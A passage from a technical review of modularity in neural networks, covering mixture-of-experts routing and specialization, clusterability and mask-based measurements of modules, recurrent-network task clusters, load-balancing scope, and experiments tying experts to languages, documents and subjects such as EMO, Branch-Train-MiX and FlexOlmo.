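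Sarkar and colleagues provide better evidence that the division itself matters. They split experts into smaller ones while keeping the total parameters, sparsity and tokens the same. The loss fell until each expert was a quarter of its original width, then levelled off or rose slightly at an eighth. The total parameter count didn't change, so it can't explain the improvement. A likely reason is that smaller experts give the router more combinations to choose from. There are 28 ways to choose two experts from eight, but over ten million to choose eight from 32. This benefit of finer division doesn't require any expert to correspond to a recognizable subtask.

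If designers keep splitting experts into smaller ones, the experts eventually stop being modules in any useful sense. *Mixture of Lookup Key-Value Experts* (2025) describes memory layers in which each expert is a single vector. A layer can have millions of these experts, and fewer than one in a thousand may be active. A single vector has no internal connections, so it lacks the strong internal interactions that define a module.

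*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) moved some of the experts' parameters into a lookup table called Engram, keeping total parameters and training compute fixed. A combination of experts and table gave the lowest loss, beating a pure mixture of experts at both compute budgets tested. Some of what the experts contributed must therefore have been storage that a table could provide more efficiently. But moving too many parameters into the table raised the loss again, so the experts also contributed something the table could not replace.

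Another way to remove the capacity advantage is to run all the experts on every input. Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, using image classifiers with the same total number of parameters. One classifier ended in a single network with 512 hidden units, and another in eight experts with 64 units each. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the single network scored 87.86% and the eight experts scored 88.24%, a difference small enough to arise by chance between two training runs. A version that activated only two of the eight experts scored 88.16%.

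This is a limited test, because the experts made up only about 2% of the parameters and the rest of the network was shared. Most experts still came to specialize in one or two image classes each, but this clear specialization made almost no difference to accuracy.

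## Measurements of modular structure in trained networks

The dense networks in these comparisons may have developed modules during training without being designed to. If they did, enforcing modularity might do little harm, because a similar structure would have formed anyway. If the usual measurements detect no modules, modules may not help with the task, or they may exist in a form those measurements miss.

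### Clusters in the weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues treat a trained network as a set of units joined by links, and take the absolute size of each weight as the strength of the link. An algorithm divides the units into 12 clusters, looking for a division with a low normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ_c (weight of links leaving c) / (weight of all link-ends attached to c)

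In the opening example of two triangles joined by an edge, each triangle has seven edge-ends and one edge leaving it, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's weight that leads outside it, here 1/7.

Any network with uneven weights has some clusters by chance, so Filan and colleagues also clustered copies of each network after shuffling the weights within each layer many times. They had removed 90% of the weights from every network except the two trained on ImageNet. The table gives their n-cuts as shares.

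| Network | Weight leaving the clusters, trained | Same weights, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dense network, handwritten digits | 74% | 77% |
| Same, trained with dropout | 70% | 77% |
| Same, with a penalty on the absolute size of weights | 84% | 23% |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 87% | 84% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 34% | 35% |

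Four of the six are more clustered than their shuffled copies, though mostly by a few percentage points. The difference is statistically reliable, but in the simple networks about 70% or more of the weight still crosses between clusters. An earlier version of the paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called its networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The two halves of Béna and Goodman's networks showed little or no specialization even when only 15% of the connections crossed between them. The comparison is rough because 12 clusters have more boundaries than two halves, but it gives little reason to expect such weak clusters to have separate functions.

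Clustering can find real divisions in a trained network. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017) tested this on a case with a known answer by training one network on the merged data of three independent networks. The clustering method split the trained network back into three.

Filan and colleagues also looked for the cause of the clusters. Computations that can run in parallel seemed to matter more than differences between types of input, which they had suspected first. If different regions of a network handled different types of input, a network trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines should be more clustered than a network trained on either alone, but its n-cut fell between the two. When a network had to add two digits shown side by side, the share of weight leaving the clusters was six percentage points lower than in the shuffled copies. The difference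 was only one point when both digits were always the same, so that the network could read either one. With pictures of clothing, however, the two versions of the task hardly differed.

The clusters seem to come from learning, not just from the optimizer. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which were too many to memorize, and the networks ended up no more clustered than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 noise images, the networks memorized every label and became about as clustered as those trained on real digits. Random labels contain nothing that could carry over to new images, so clusters in the weights are no sign that a network will generalize.

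### Masks that isolate a function

A cluster of weights may have no particular function. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore worked in the other direction, choosing a function and searching for the weights that perform it:

1. Train a network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight an adjustable probability of staying in the network. Draw random masks, each of which keeps some weights and removes the rest, and test the masked network on the chosen function only.
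3. Adjust the probabilities to improve performance on that function, with a small penalty for keeping weights.
4. Keep the weights that end with a probability above one-half.

Choosing which weights to keep for one function is a kind of training, so the resulting mask could in principle create an ability that the full network never used. A better test is to invert the mask, keeping only the weights it removed. If those weights can still perform a second function, even though they weren't selected for it, the two functions rely on different weights.

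Csordás and colleagues used this method to test whether trained networks use different modules for different functions and reuse the same module wherever a function recurs, as a good modular design should.

Csordás and colleagues found that their networks used different weights for different operations to some extent. In one task, a network had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input, with the same input and output units for both operations. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues caution that this separation may still be too weak to prevent interference.

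The networks did not have the second property. In another task, they had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each and using separate input and output units for each sum. They learned addition twice, in two separate places. In a feed-forward network, the weights selected for the first sum got 100% of first sums right and 1% of second sums, which is the level of guessing. Without those weights, the network got 20% of first sums and 94% of second sums right. A recurrent network without the weights selected for the first sum got 2% of first sums and 100% of second sums right.

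The network learned separate adders for the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) even when it received only one pair at a time and so never needed two adders at once. Csordás and colleagues think the difficulty is in moving the data. To reuse one adder, a network has to route c and d to the same inputs as a and b, encoded the same way, and then send the sum to a different output. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry a signal also transform it, and training seldom finds weights that pass it on unchanged.

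Learning the same thing twice wastes data, so enforcing modularity can help here, as it did for Patil and colleagues' networks, which were built to reuse one module. Convolutional networks have long relied on the same idea, applying one set of weights at every position in an image.

Duplication can also hurt generalization to new combinations. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, using data that included every type of combination. They then trained masks on a subset of the data in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The subset still contained "twice" with other verbs, so the masks should have kept any general rule for "twice". But the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump". In one network, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump move. The full networks could handle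 these commands, but apparently by using weights specific to particular combinations.

Image classifiers also had weights that served a single class. When Csordás and colleagues removed the weights used only for "airplane", the network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly.

### Clusters of neurons in recurrent networks

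Neuroscientists ask a related question about the brain, where the same circuits perform many tasks. In 2019, one group trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks from animal experiments, such as remembering a direction or reporting the stronger of two signals. They measured how much each unit's activity varied during each task. In one network, the units fell into about a dozen clusters, each active in its own set of tasks.

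Disabling a cluster shows which tasks need it, and leaving only that cluster active, as in *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*, shows which tasks it can do alone. In the 2019 networks, disabling one cluster impaired performance on the tasks that require responding in the direction opposite the stimulus. Another cluster served both immediate and delayed comparisons. The networks therefore reused these clusters for steps that several tasks share.

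The inputs may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the duplicated adders. Tasks that shared a cluster usually received their signals through the same input units. When the same comparison involved two different senses, with separate input units, the network developed a separate cluster for each sense. Csordás and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which sharing depends more on where signals enter and leave the network than on whether the computation is the same.

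Whether clusters formed depended mostly on the activation function, which converts a unit's total input into its output. Most networks using functions with no upper limit, such as softplus, formed more than five clusters. Most networks using tanh, which keeps every output between −1 and 1, formed the fewest clusters the method allowed. The neuroscientists could not explain this difference.

### Modules that do not line up with neurons

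The tanh networks might still have divided their work in a way that no grouping of neurons would reveal. Suppose a network keeps track of two quantities, p for one task and q for another, and its two neurons have activities

h₁ = (p + q)/√2 and h₂ = (p − q)/√2

Disabling either neuron damages both p and q. But p equals (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q equals (h₁ − h₂)/√2, so removing the first combination from the activity of both neurons erases p and leaves q intact. Each combination is a direction in activation space, whose axes are the activities of the individual neurons. Here, the two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes can align each direction with a single axis.

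Separating two quantities sometimes takes a general linear map, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it. For example, if h₁ = p + q and h₂ = q, then h₁ − h₂ gives p and h₂ gives q, but these two directions are not at right angles, so a rotation alone cannot separate them.

Saha and colleagues turn these cases into three levels of modularity. At the strictest level, two functions use different neurons. At the next level, they use different sets of directions after a rotation. The loosest level allows any invertible linear map that doesn't distort the space too much. Each level includes the ones before it, since regrouping neurons is a special case of rotation, which is itself a special case of such a map.

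They test each division by disabling one part while the network runs, then the other. Their score for a double dissociation is

DDI = min(Δ₁, Δ₂) − max(δ₁, δ₂)

or zero if this is negative. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the losses of accuracy on the two tasks when each one's own part is disabled, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the losses on the other task. Suppose disabling the first part costs 60 points on task 1 and 10 on task 2, while disabling the second costs 50 on task 2 and 5 on task 1. The score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

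Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks similar to the earlier ones and compared two tasks with no computation in common. One required responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other required choosing the stronger of two stimuli.

| Division of the network's activity | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Between groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
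| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks had no separate modules at the level of neurons. About 30% of their neurons favoured one task, but disabling them harmed the other task just as much. Searching for a better grouping of neurons raised the score only to 0.08. After a rotation or a linear map, the same networks showed a clear double dissociation.

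The control experiments are important because a flexible enough search might find a division in any network. In a separate set of networks, which had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the learned linear maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of distortion and 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. The method also failed, as it should, when one task was the same comparison as the other with a delay added. The best score was then 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks, evidently because the two tasks relied on the same mechanism and no linear map could separate them.

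The scores are best read as minimums. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as well as the best rotation. In the softplus networks, the linear map that the search found scored slightly lower than the rotation, so either the search missed better solutions or the measurements were noisy.

The motion-and-colour networks also show why it matters to disable a part as well as read information from it, since information can be easy to read in a place where the network doesn't use it. A single direction in their activity predicted 77% of the variation in the motion signal, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing 15 directions found by the linear map cut accuracy on motion by about 39 points, to the level of guessing, and accuracy on colour by less than four points.

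Saha and colleagues' evidence about larger models is therefore weaker. In an image model, they looked for one set of directions for a picture's content and another for its artistic style. They tested each set by using it to retrieve similar images, but did not disable either one. With groups of neurons, the style set was only 1.1 times as likely as the content set to retrieve images in the same style. After a rotation it was 7.2 times as likely, and after a general linear map 16 times. Grammar and meaning separated in a similar way in language models. These results show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the models use them separately.

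Recurrent networks also seem to separate computations only where the tasks differ. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five choice tasks. Four of the tasks used largely the same directions. The fifth, which required the network to remember options shown one after another, used directions nearly at right angles to those.

A set of directions is a module only in the functional sense. Two functions can use different directions even if every neuron takes part in both, and the connections between neurons need not fall into groups. Splitting a layer into blocks is a much stricter constraint, because it ties each function to particular neurons. If a dense network can already keep two functions apart along different directions, the blocks may add little protection against interference.

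### What experts respond to

The modules in a mixture of experts are easy to find because the designer defines them, but it is much harder to establish what each one does. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang and colleagues argue that an expert's function depends mostly on the rest of the model.

Because the router computes its scores as xᵀW, the scores for two tokens with representations x and x′ differ by (x − x′)ᵀW. If the representations are nearly the same, so are the scores, and the two tokens will mostly go to the same experts. Tokens with different representations can also get similar scores, because W may ignore some of the differences. For example, if W uses only the first number in each representation, the tokens (2, 5) and (2, −5) go to the same expert. In five language models, Wang and colleagues found that similar tokens always had similar scores, but so did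 some dissimilar tokens.

On this account, experts specialize because the layers before them have already arranged the text by similarity. Texts from different fields tend to activate different experts because their representations differ. But researchers can't know what an expert specializes in without understanding those representations, which is an unsolved problem in dense models too.

Load balancing may also discourage a router from sending a subject to its own experts when a batch covers only that subject. If all the tokens in a batch shared a component, and the router gave that component a high score for one expert, it would favour that expert for every token. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that balancing the load makes the router score the shared component equally for all experts, so that it no longer affects the choice. In a batch that covers only one subject,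 the subject itself may be the shared component.

Wang and colleagues tested whether routing follows the content of a problem. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the busiest experts that together handled 80% of the tokens. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 20 experts that share 15 have an overlap of 15/25, or 60%.

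When different models answered the same question, the routing of their solutions overlapped by about 60%. That was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different questions, and well below the overlap between one model's repeated attempts at the same question. The wording and style of a solution evidently affected the routing about as much as the mathematics did.

The 60% overlap means little by itself. If every expert handled the same number of tokens, each list would contain 80% of the experts, and two random lists of that length would overlap by 0.8/1.2, or 67%. Real usage is less even, so the overlap expected by chance is probably lower. Even so, the comparison between conditions is more informative than the 60% figure.

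Routing also changes when a model starts writing. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used nearly the same experts to read an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon, but it used different experts once it began to answer the question. When Wang and colleagues removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers, the model's prediction loss on prompts rose by less than 10%. The loss rose substantially on text that included the model's answers, so a test on prompts alone would have made most of these experts look useless.

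### Unrelated topics in one expert

An expert might still have a clear speciality that overlap scores can't reveal. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) examined whether each expert covers one broad domain, such as medicine, or several small, unrelated ones.

Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to describe text in smaller units than whole subjects. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set, where each feature ideally stands for one recognizable thing. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups.

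An expert's 20 features would all fall into one group if it had a single speciality, and into about 16.6 groups on average if the features were selected at random. The actual averages were 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, a smaller open model. One expert responded to both C programming directives and names of spices and herbs, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

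Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence that each expert handles a collection of small domains, and it is strong evidence against a single narrow speciality. But the averages are about a third of the way from the value expected by chance to the value if all of an expert's features fell in one group, so the features are more alike than a random set. The test is also strict, because a broad field such as medicine could easily spread over several of the 50 groups.

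Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated topics may share an expert because they seldom appear together and therefore rarely interfere. This resembles superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The usual argument for specialists is almost the opposite, that similar inputs should share an expert because training on some can improve performance on the others.

Descriptions built from many small features also predicted routing better than simpler ones, though they still missed much of it. Lasy and colleagues gave a language model a description of an expert and asked it whether the expert had processed highlighted words in new passages. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and completeness, its answers scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always answering yes would score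 0.26.

These findings are consistent with reports that removing certain experts mainly affects one language or one behaviour. Lasy and colleagues point out that such a result shows that the expert contributes to that function, not that it does nothing else. An expert that often processes Spanish may still process mostly other inputs. Experiments that assign experts to chosen domains are different because the designer decides the division in advance.

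### Why observation cannot show cause

Trained networks often contain functions that an experimenter can disable separately, but the divisions need not follow neurons, experts or topics that people would recognize. None of these measurements shows that networks work well because of these divisions.

Disabling part of a trained network shows what that network relies on, but not how well it would have done if training had arranged the same functions differently. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, softplus and tanh networks both got more than 95% right on all 11 tasks, although only the softplus networks divided the work between groups of neurons. Such modules were therefore not necessary for good performance on those tasks.

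Training settings can also determine whether modules appear. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) discusses networks that respond to one of two features of a stimulus, depending on context. If the output weights start out large, training barely changes the other weights, so the input weights stay random and the neurons respond to random mixtures of the features. With other settings, the neurons may or may not form groups. The task is the same in every case, so finding groups in one network doesn't show that the task requires them.

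Comparing many networks would not show whether modularity affects accuracy either, because some other factor may affect both. For instance, dropout made Filan and colleagues' simple networks more clustered, but it also changes how closely a network fits its data. Their pruned networks scored 97.9% on new digits with dropout and 98.4% without it, but the difference may not be due to clustering.

To test whether modularity has a causal effect, researchers have to change it while keeping the rest of training the same. Filan and colleagues did this in two ways. In one, they randomly assigned each hidden unit to one of ten groups before training, multiplied the starting weights between groups by 0.6 and those within groups by 4.6, then trained as usual. In the pruned digit networks, the share of weight leaving the clusters fell from 74% to 48%, while accuracy on new digits was practically unchanged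 at 98.3%. The method changed the structure of convolutional networks much less.

The other experiment penalized smaller networks during training unless their weights separated easily into clusters. Before pruning, accuracy was 95.9% with the penalty and 95.7% without it. After pruning, it was 89.6% with the penalty and 93.4% without it, so clustering seems to have made the networks less able to lose connections without losing accuracy. There was no reason to expect random groups to fit the task, and classifying handwritten digits is easy enough that small effects in either direction could go undetected.

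## Experiments that tie experts to human categories

Matching modules to divisions that exist in the data is a better test of enforced modularity than using random groups. Researchers have tried this with mixture-of-experts language models, tying experts to languages, documents, subjects and kinds of fact. The natural baseline is a standard mixture, whose router can send each token to any expert and tends to choose based on wording more than subject matter.

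### Eight languages and 32 experts

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon (2026) built a dataset whose main division, by language, is clear. It contains equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. They chose languages with different scripts so that the language of many tokens can be identified without context. Their model has a single transformer layer with 32 experts and activates four for each token, so every language can have four experts of its own. The model has 270 million parameters, 50 million of them active, and they trained it on about 10.5 billion tokens.

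Some tokens, such as digits, punctuation marks and many names, appear in all eight languages. To identify these, Falke and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the language from a single token, and it was right 79% of the time. They gave it no context, since otherwise it could have labelled a comma correctly from the words around it. They counted a token as language-specific if the classifier labelled it correctly with high confidence, and as generic otherwise. They could vary the share of language-specific tokens from none to all by moving the confidence threshold.

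They then restricted the routing of language-specific tokens. A Thai word could go only to the four Thai experts, because they set the router's scores for the other 28 to minus infinity. Generic tokens could go to any four experts.

Falke and colleagues got the worst loss when they sent every token to its own language's experts. Letting the router learn every assignment worked better, though the result depended on the balancing settings. Fixing the assignments for about half of the tokens, those whose language was clearest, and leaving the rest to the router gave a better loss than any learned router they tested.

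The strict version probably did badly because it prevented transfer between languages. Assigning every token by language effectively gives the model eight separate feed-forward networks, and each has to learn separately how to process commas and dates. Separating Thai words from Hebrew words does less harm, since what the model learns about a Thai word is unlikely to help much with a Hebrew one.

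The partly fixed router had little information that a learned router lacked, because its language-specific tokens were the ones that a classifier could recognize without context. A learned router could in principle have arrived at the same division, but training apparently did not produce it, much as training failed to match the oracle in Mittal and colleagues' experiments. In this case, at least, a category that people understand helped the model learn.

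But the data suited the method unusually well. The languages had equal shares of the text, and the experts divided evenly into eight groups of four. Related languages, such as Spanish and Italian, could lose more from having separate experts. Choosing which tokens to fix also involved trying several thresholds and comparing the losses, so a designer could not have known from the languages alone how strictly to apply the language categories.

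### Balancing over one text or many

How much load balancing discourages specialization depends on how many tokens it covers at a time, which Falke and colleagues call the balancing scope.

Suppose a batch contains eight sequences of equal length, one in each of eight languages, and each language uses only its own four experts. Over the whole batch, the 32 experts share the work equally, but within the Thai sequence, four experts do all of it. The standard balancing loss, before multiplying by the constant α, is 1 for the whole batch but 8 for the Thai sequence alone. If training applies this loss to each sequence separately, it pushes the router to spread each language over all 32 experts, so every expert ends up processing all eight languages.

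Many training programs balance this way by default. Each device balances only the tokens it holds, and in a large training run those often come from a single sequence. Falke and colleagues point out that engineers tend to confuse two purposes of balancing, preventing collapse and keeping all the chips busy. The first only requires every expert to receive enough tokens over the course of training, while the second requires an even load at every step.

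The specialization score was the share of an expert's language-specific tokens that came from its most common language, averaged over the experts. An expert whose language-specific tokens were 60% Thai would score 0.6. The experiments also measured how evenly the experts were used. When balancing was done over one sequence at a time, weakening the penalty made the experts more specialized but left some of them underused. Balancing over up to 64 sequences allowed the experts to be both specialized and well used.

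Across 98 settings, the loss tended to be lower when experts were both more specialized and more evenly used. The rank correlation between the loss and a combined score for the two was −0.80, where −1 would mean that a higher score always came with a lower loss. The choice among four balancing methods mattered much less than the scope.

Another common practice is to limit how many tokens an expert can accept at each step and let the excess tokens skip the experts altogether. When the limits were strict, the advantage disappeared and specialization fell. The best loss then came from strong balancing over few sequences, because that kept the experts from exceeding their limits.

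Falke and colleagues then tested the balancing scope on a model 35 times larger, with 9.6 billion parameters, 0.8 billion of them active. They trained it on two trillion tokens of Dolma3, an ordinary mixture of training text, and compared scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences. The experts were about equally busy in all three cases, but a larger scope gave a lower loss on every set of held-out text. The improvement was greatest on specialized text, such as mathematics and scientific papers.

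This is good evidence that the scope matters in larger models, but it doesn't show whether assigning experts by language would help them, because none had assigned experts. The role of specialization is also an inference, since the specialization score requires tokens with known categories.

The language results may not carry over easily to ordinary text. Falke and colleagues also trained small models on Dolma3 with the same 98 settings. The scores from the language data barely predicted the loss there, with a rank correlation of −0.28. They attribute this to noise and the uneven mixture of subjects. Another possible explanation is that specialization helps less when the data have no clean division.

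### One pool of experts for each document

Text is harder to label by subject than by language. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) avoids the need for subject labels by using document boundaries. Because most documents stay on one subject, it requires all the tokens in a document to choose from the same limited pool of experts. Its main purpose is to let users whose computers have little memory load only the experts for one subject.

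In each mixture-of-experts layer, training works like this:

1. The router gives each token a probability for every expert, as usual.
2. The layer averages these probabilities over all the tokens in the document.
3. The d experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
4. The layer sets each token's probabilities for experts outside the pool to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1.
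5. Each token goes to the experts in the pool with the highest remaining probabilities.

Suppose a document has two tokens and a layer has four experts, with one active per token and a pool of two. The router gives the first token probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, and the second 0.10, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.10. The averages are 0.35, 0.325, 0.25 and 0.075, so the pool contains experts 1 and 2. The second token, which would have gone to expert 3 in a standard model, goes to expert 2 instead, with a rescaled probability of 0.35/(0.10 + 0.35), or 0.78.

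The pool size d determines how strict the rule is. If d equals the number of active experts, every token in the document uses the same experts, and if d equals the total number of experts, the model is a standard mixture of experts. In a short trial, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 worked best with about 32 experts, and its MMLU score fell from 36.6 with 32 experts to 33.6 with all of them. Wang and colleagues therefore drew a new pool size at random for each document, which raised the score with all experts to 38.1.

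The rule would conflict with balancing over a single document, which spreads the document's tokens across experts while the pool keeps them together. Wang and colleagues found that training was unstable when they balanced over a single document and stable when they balanced over many, which agrees with the Amazon results.

Their main model has 14 billion parameters, one billion of them active, and 128 experts per layer, with eight active per token. They trained it on one trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion. They also trained a standard mixture with the same architecture on the same data. To choose experts for a subject such as physics, they ran sample questions through the model and kept the experts with the highest average probabilities in each layer.

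When EMO, the model with document pools, kept only 25% of its experts, its accuracy fell by about one point, compared with more than 10 for the standard mixture. With 12.5%, the drops were about three points and about 15. On MMLU, EMO scored 42.8 with all its experts, 41.4 with 32 and 39.9 with 16. Guessing on this test scores 25%, so a 10-point drop removes more than half of the standard model's lead over guessing. The standard model still did poorly with a better method of choosing experts, while a single sample with worked examples was enough to choose EMO's.

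The claim that the full model "matches" a standard one is less secure. Wang and colleagues tested both with all their experts after two lengths of training:

| Test | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens | Standard, 130 billion tokens | EMO, 130 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (MC9) | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Five tests with written answers (Gen5) | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
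| Exam questions (MMLU) | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

EMO did better than the standard model on MMLU and worse on the other four tests at both training lengths. After a trillion tokens, its average score was about one point lower. GSM8K has only 1,319 questions, so the gap on that test alone could be chance. But the Gen5 tests have almost 40,000 questions in total, and the gap there was 1.8 points at both training lengths. It would be fairer to describe EMO as close to a standard model but slightly worse.

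The drop in performance may come from the constraint itself, because a document that mixes subjects has to use a single pool of experts. Another possible cause is the averaging, which makes the pool depend on the whole document. During training, the choice of experts for an early word therefore depends on later text, which doesn't exist yet when the model generates text.

Small pools also failed on questions without a clear subject. In MMLU's catch-all category, "other", EMO's subsets of 8 and 32 experts did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages because it doesn't represent a specific subject. That is reasonable for judging how well a user can extract one subject, but the averages then cover only categories with a clear subject.

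EMO developed experts for recognizable subjects without being trained on subject labels. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by their routing, the standard model produced groups such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO produced groups such as health, film reviews and US politics. EMO's training rule directly encourages tokens from one document to use the same experts, but it doesn't require two different documents about health to share them, so the rule did not guarantee groups by subject. Across 20 million web documents that already had subject labels, most pairs of subjects also used much more distinct sets of experts in EMO than in the standard model.

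The rule may not be needed from the start of training. Wang and colleagues took a standard model that had trained on a trillion tokens and applied document pools only during the last 50 billion, about 5% of its training. The resulting model scored 38.8 on MMLU with 32 experts and 42.3 with its full set. It was much more modular than a standard model but less modular than EMO.

### Experts trained on separate subjects

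A stricter method assigns whole bodies of text to experts. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of the dense model Llama-2 7B and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then made the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original into four experts in a single model, averaged the other weights, added a router and trained the whole model on the combined data for another 80 billion tokens.

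The best control is a mixture that starts with four identical copies of the original feed-forward network and trains them together. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained two versions of it, one with the same data as the subject experts and one with slightly more computation than they used. The averages in this table cover 12 tests, including some not shown separately:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | World knowledge | Average |
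|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, same data | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Four identical copies, same data | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Four identical copies, similar computation | 28.2 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Four subject experts | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 47.9 |

When trained on the same data, the subject experts scored 1.6 points higher than the identical copies. Most of this lead came from world knowledge, and the subject experts scored slightly lower in mathematics and code. These copies had trained on the three new subjects first and returned to general text only at the end, so they may have lost some of Llama-2's knowledge. The other version of the identical copies trained on the full mixture throughout, and its knowledge score was as good as the subject experts'. Separating the subjects seems to have prevented forgetting, but mixing the data throughout training seems to have done so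 too.

That leaves a lead of 0.6 points at similar computation. Sukhbaatar and colleagues attribute their method's efficiency to separate training, which needs less communication between chips and let their model process more than twice as many tokens. This practical advantage doesn't depend on subjects being a good way to divide the network.

They also tried to break up the subjects by cutting each expert into four pieces and building new experts from one piece of each. After a short period of joint training, the average on five tests fell from 34.7 to 22.2. This drop may not show that the subject division was valuable, because the router activates only two of the four experts, so a token could now use only half of any original network. Cutting a trained network in half would probably damage it whatever it had learned. When the researchers cut the experts in half without mixing them, and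 activated four halves so that both halves of an expert could run together, the score was almost unchanged at 34.5.

The labels on the experts also became less reliable during joint training. Without load balancing, the router used the mathematics expert for most inputs and hardly used the code expert. With balancing, the router used the code expert most on both code and mathematics problems. Questions about world knowledge still went mostly to the Wikipedia expert.

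Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, kept the division strict throughout. They wanted organizations to contribute experts without sharing their private data. Each organization starts with the same public model of seven billion parameters and trains a copy of the model's feed-forward networks on 50 billion tokens of its own text. The original networks stay in place during training as a second, frozen expert. Each new expert therefore learns to work alongside the same frozen one, which makes the new experts easier to combine later.

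Without this preparation, the average score of the combined model fell from 46.7 to 38.8. As with Castillo-Bolado and colleagues' sorting operations, training each part well didn't ensure that the parts would work together.

With experts for mathematics, code and educational text, the finished model scored 47.8 on average, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone. Shi and colleagues also compared it with a mixture trained on all the data together, which needed about twice as much computation to process the same data. The jointly trained mixture scored 46.3 with equal computation, and therefore about half the data, and 51.5 with equal data.

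The separate experts led the jointly trained model by 1.5 points when both used the same amount of computation, but trailed it by 3.7 when both used the same data. The 1.5-point lead is uncertain because these tests used only 100 questions per subtask. Results also varied by subject. On code, the jointly trained model outscored the separately trained one by 22.2 to 17.3, even with half the data. Morrison and colleagues' experiment found a similar trade-off, with separate experts beating a single model retrained with little compute but not a fully retrained one.

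In another test, Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code experts to a stronger model. They compared this mixture with OLMo-2 7B, a dense model trained further from the same starting point with equal training computation. The mixture scored 52.8 and the dense model 49.8. But the mixture activated three experts for each token and used 2.5 times as much computation to produce an answer, so the extra capacity may explain the difference.

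The strict division gave the designers control over what each part contributes. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. If a data owner withdraws permission, the corresponding expert can be removed without retraining the rest. Joint training doesn't allow this, so some users might accept the loss of accuracy.

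### Task labels and brain networks

Training can also encourage a human category without enforcing it. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, did this with kinds of fact, such as which country a place is in. They gave each kind of fact a target expert and added a penalty to the usual loss:

router loss = −(1/N) Σ_x log p(x, e_x)

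N is the number of tokens, e_x is the target expert for token x, and p(x, e_x) is the probability that the router gives that expert. A token's penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.11 as this probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The researchers multiplied the penalty by 0.2, so the router can still send a token to a different expert if that improves predictions enough.

Nandakumar and colleagues prove that a one-layer mixture can store each kind of fact in its own expert. The expert needs at most one hidden unit for each fact and one for each position in each sentence pattern. With 200 facts and five patterns of up to ten words, that is at most 250 units, however many other kinds of fact the model stores. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but not that training would produce it or that it would be more accurate than a dense one. They also prove that a dense network can keep the facts in separate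 groups of units.

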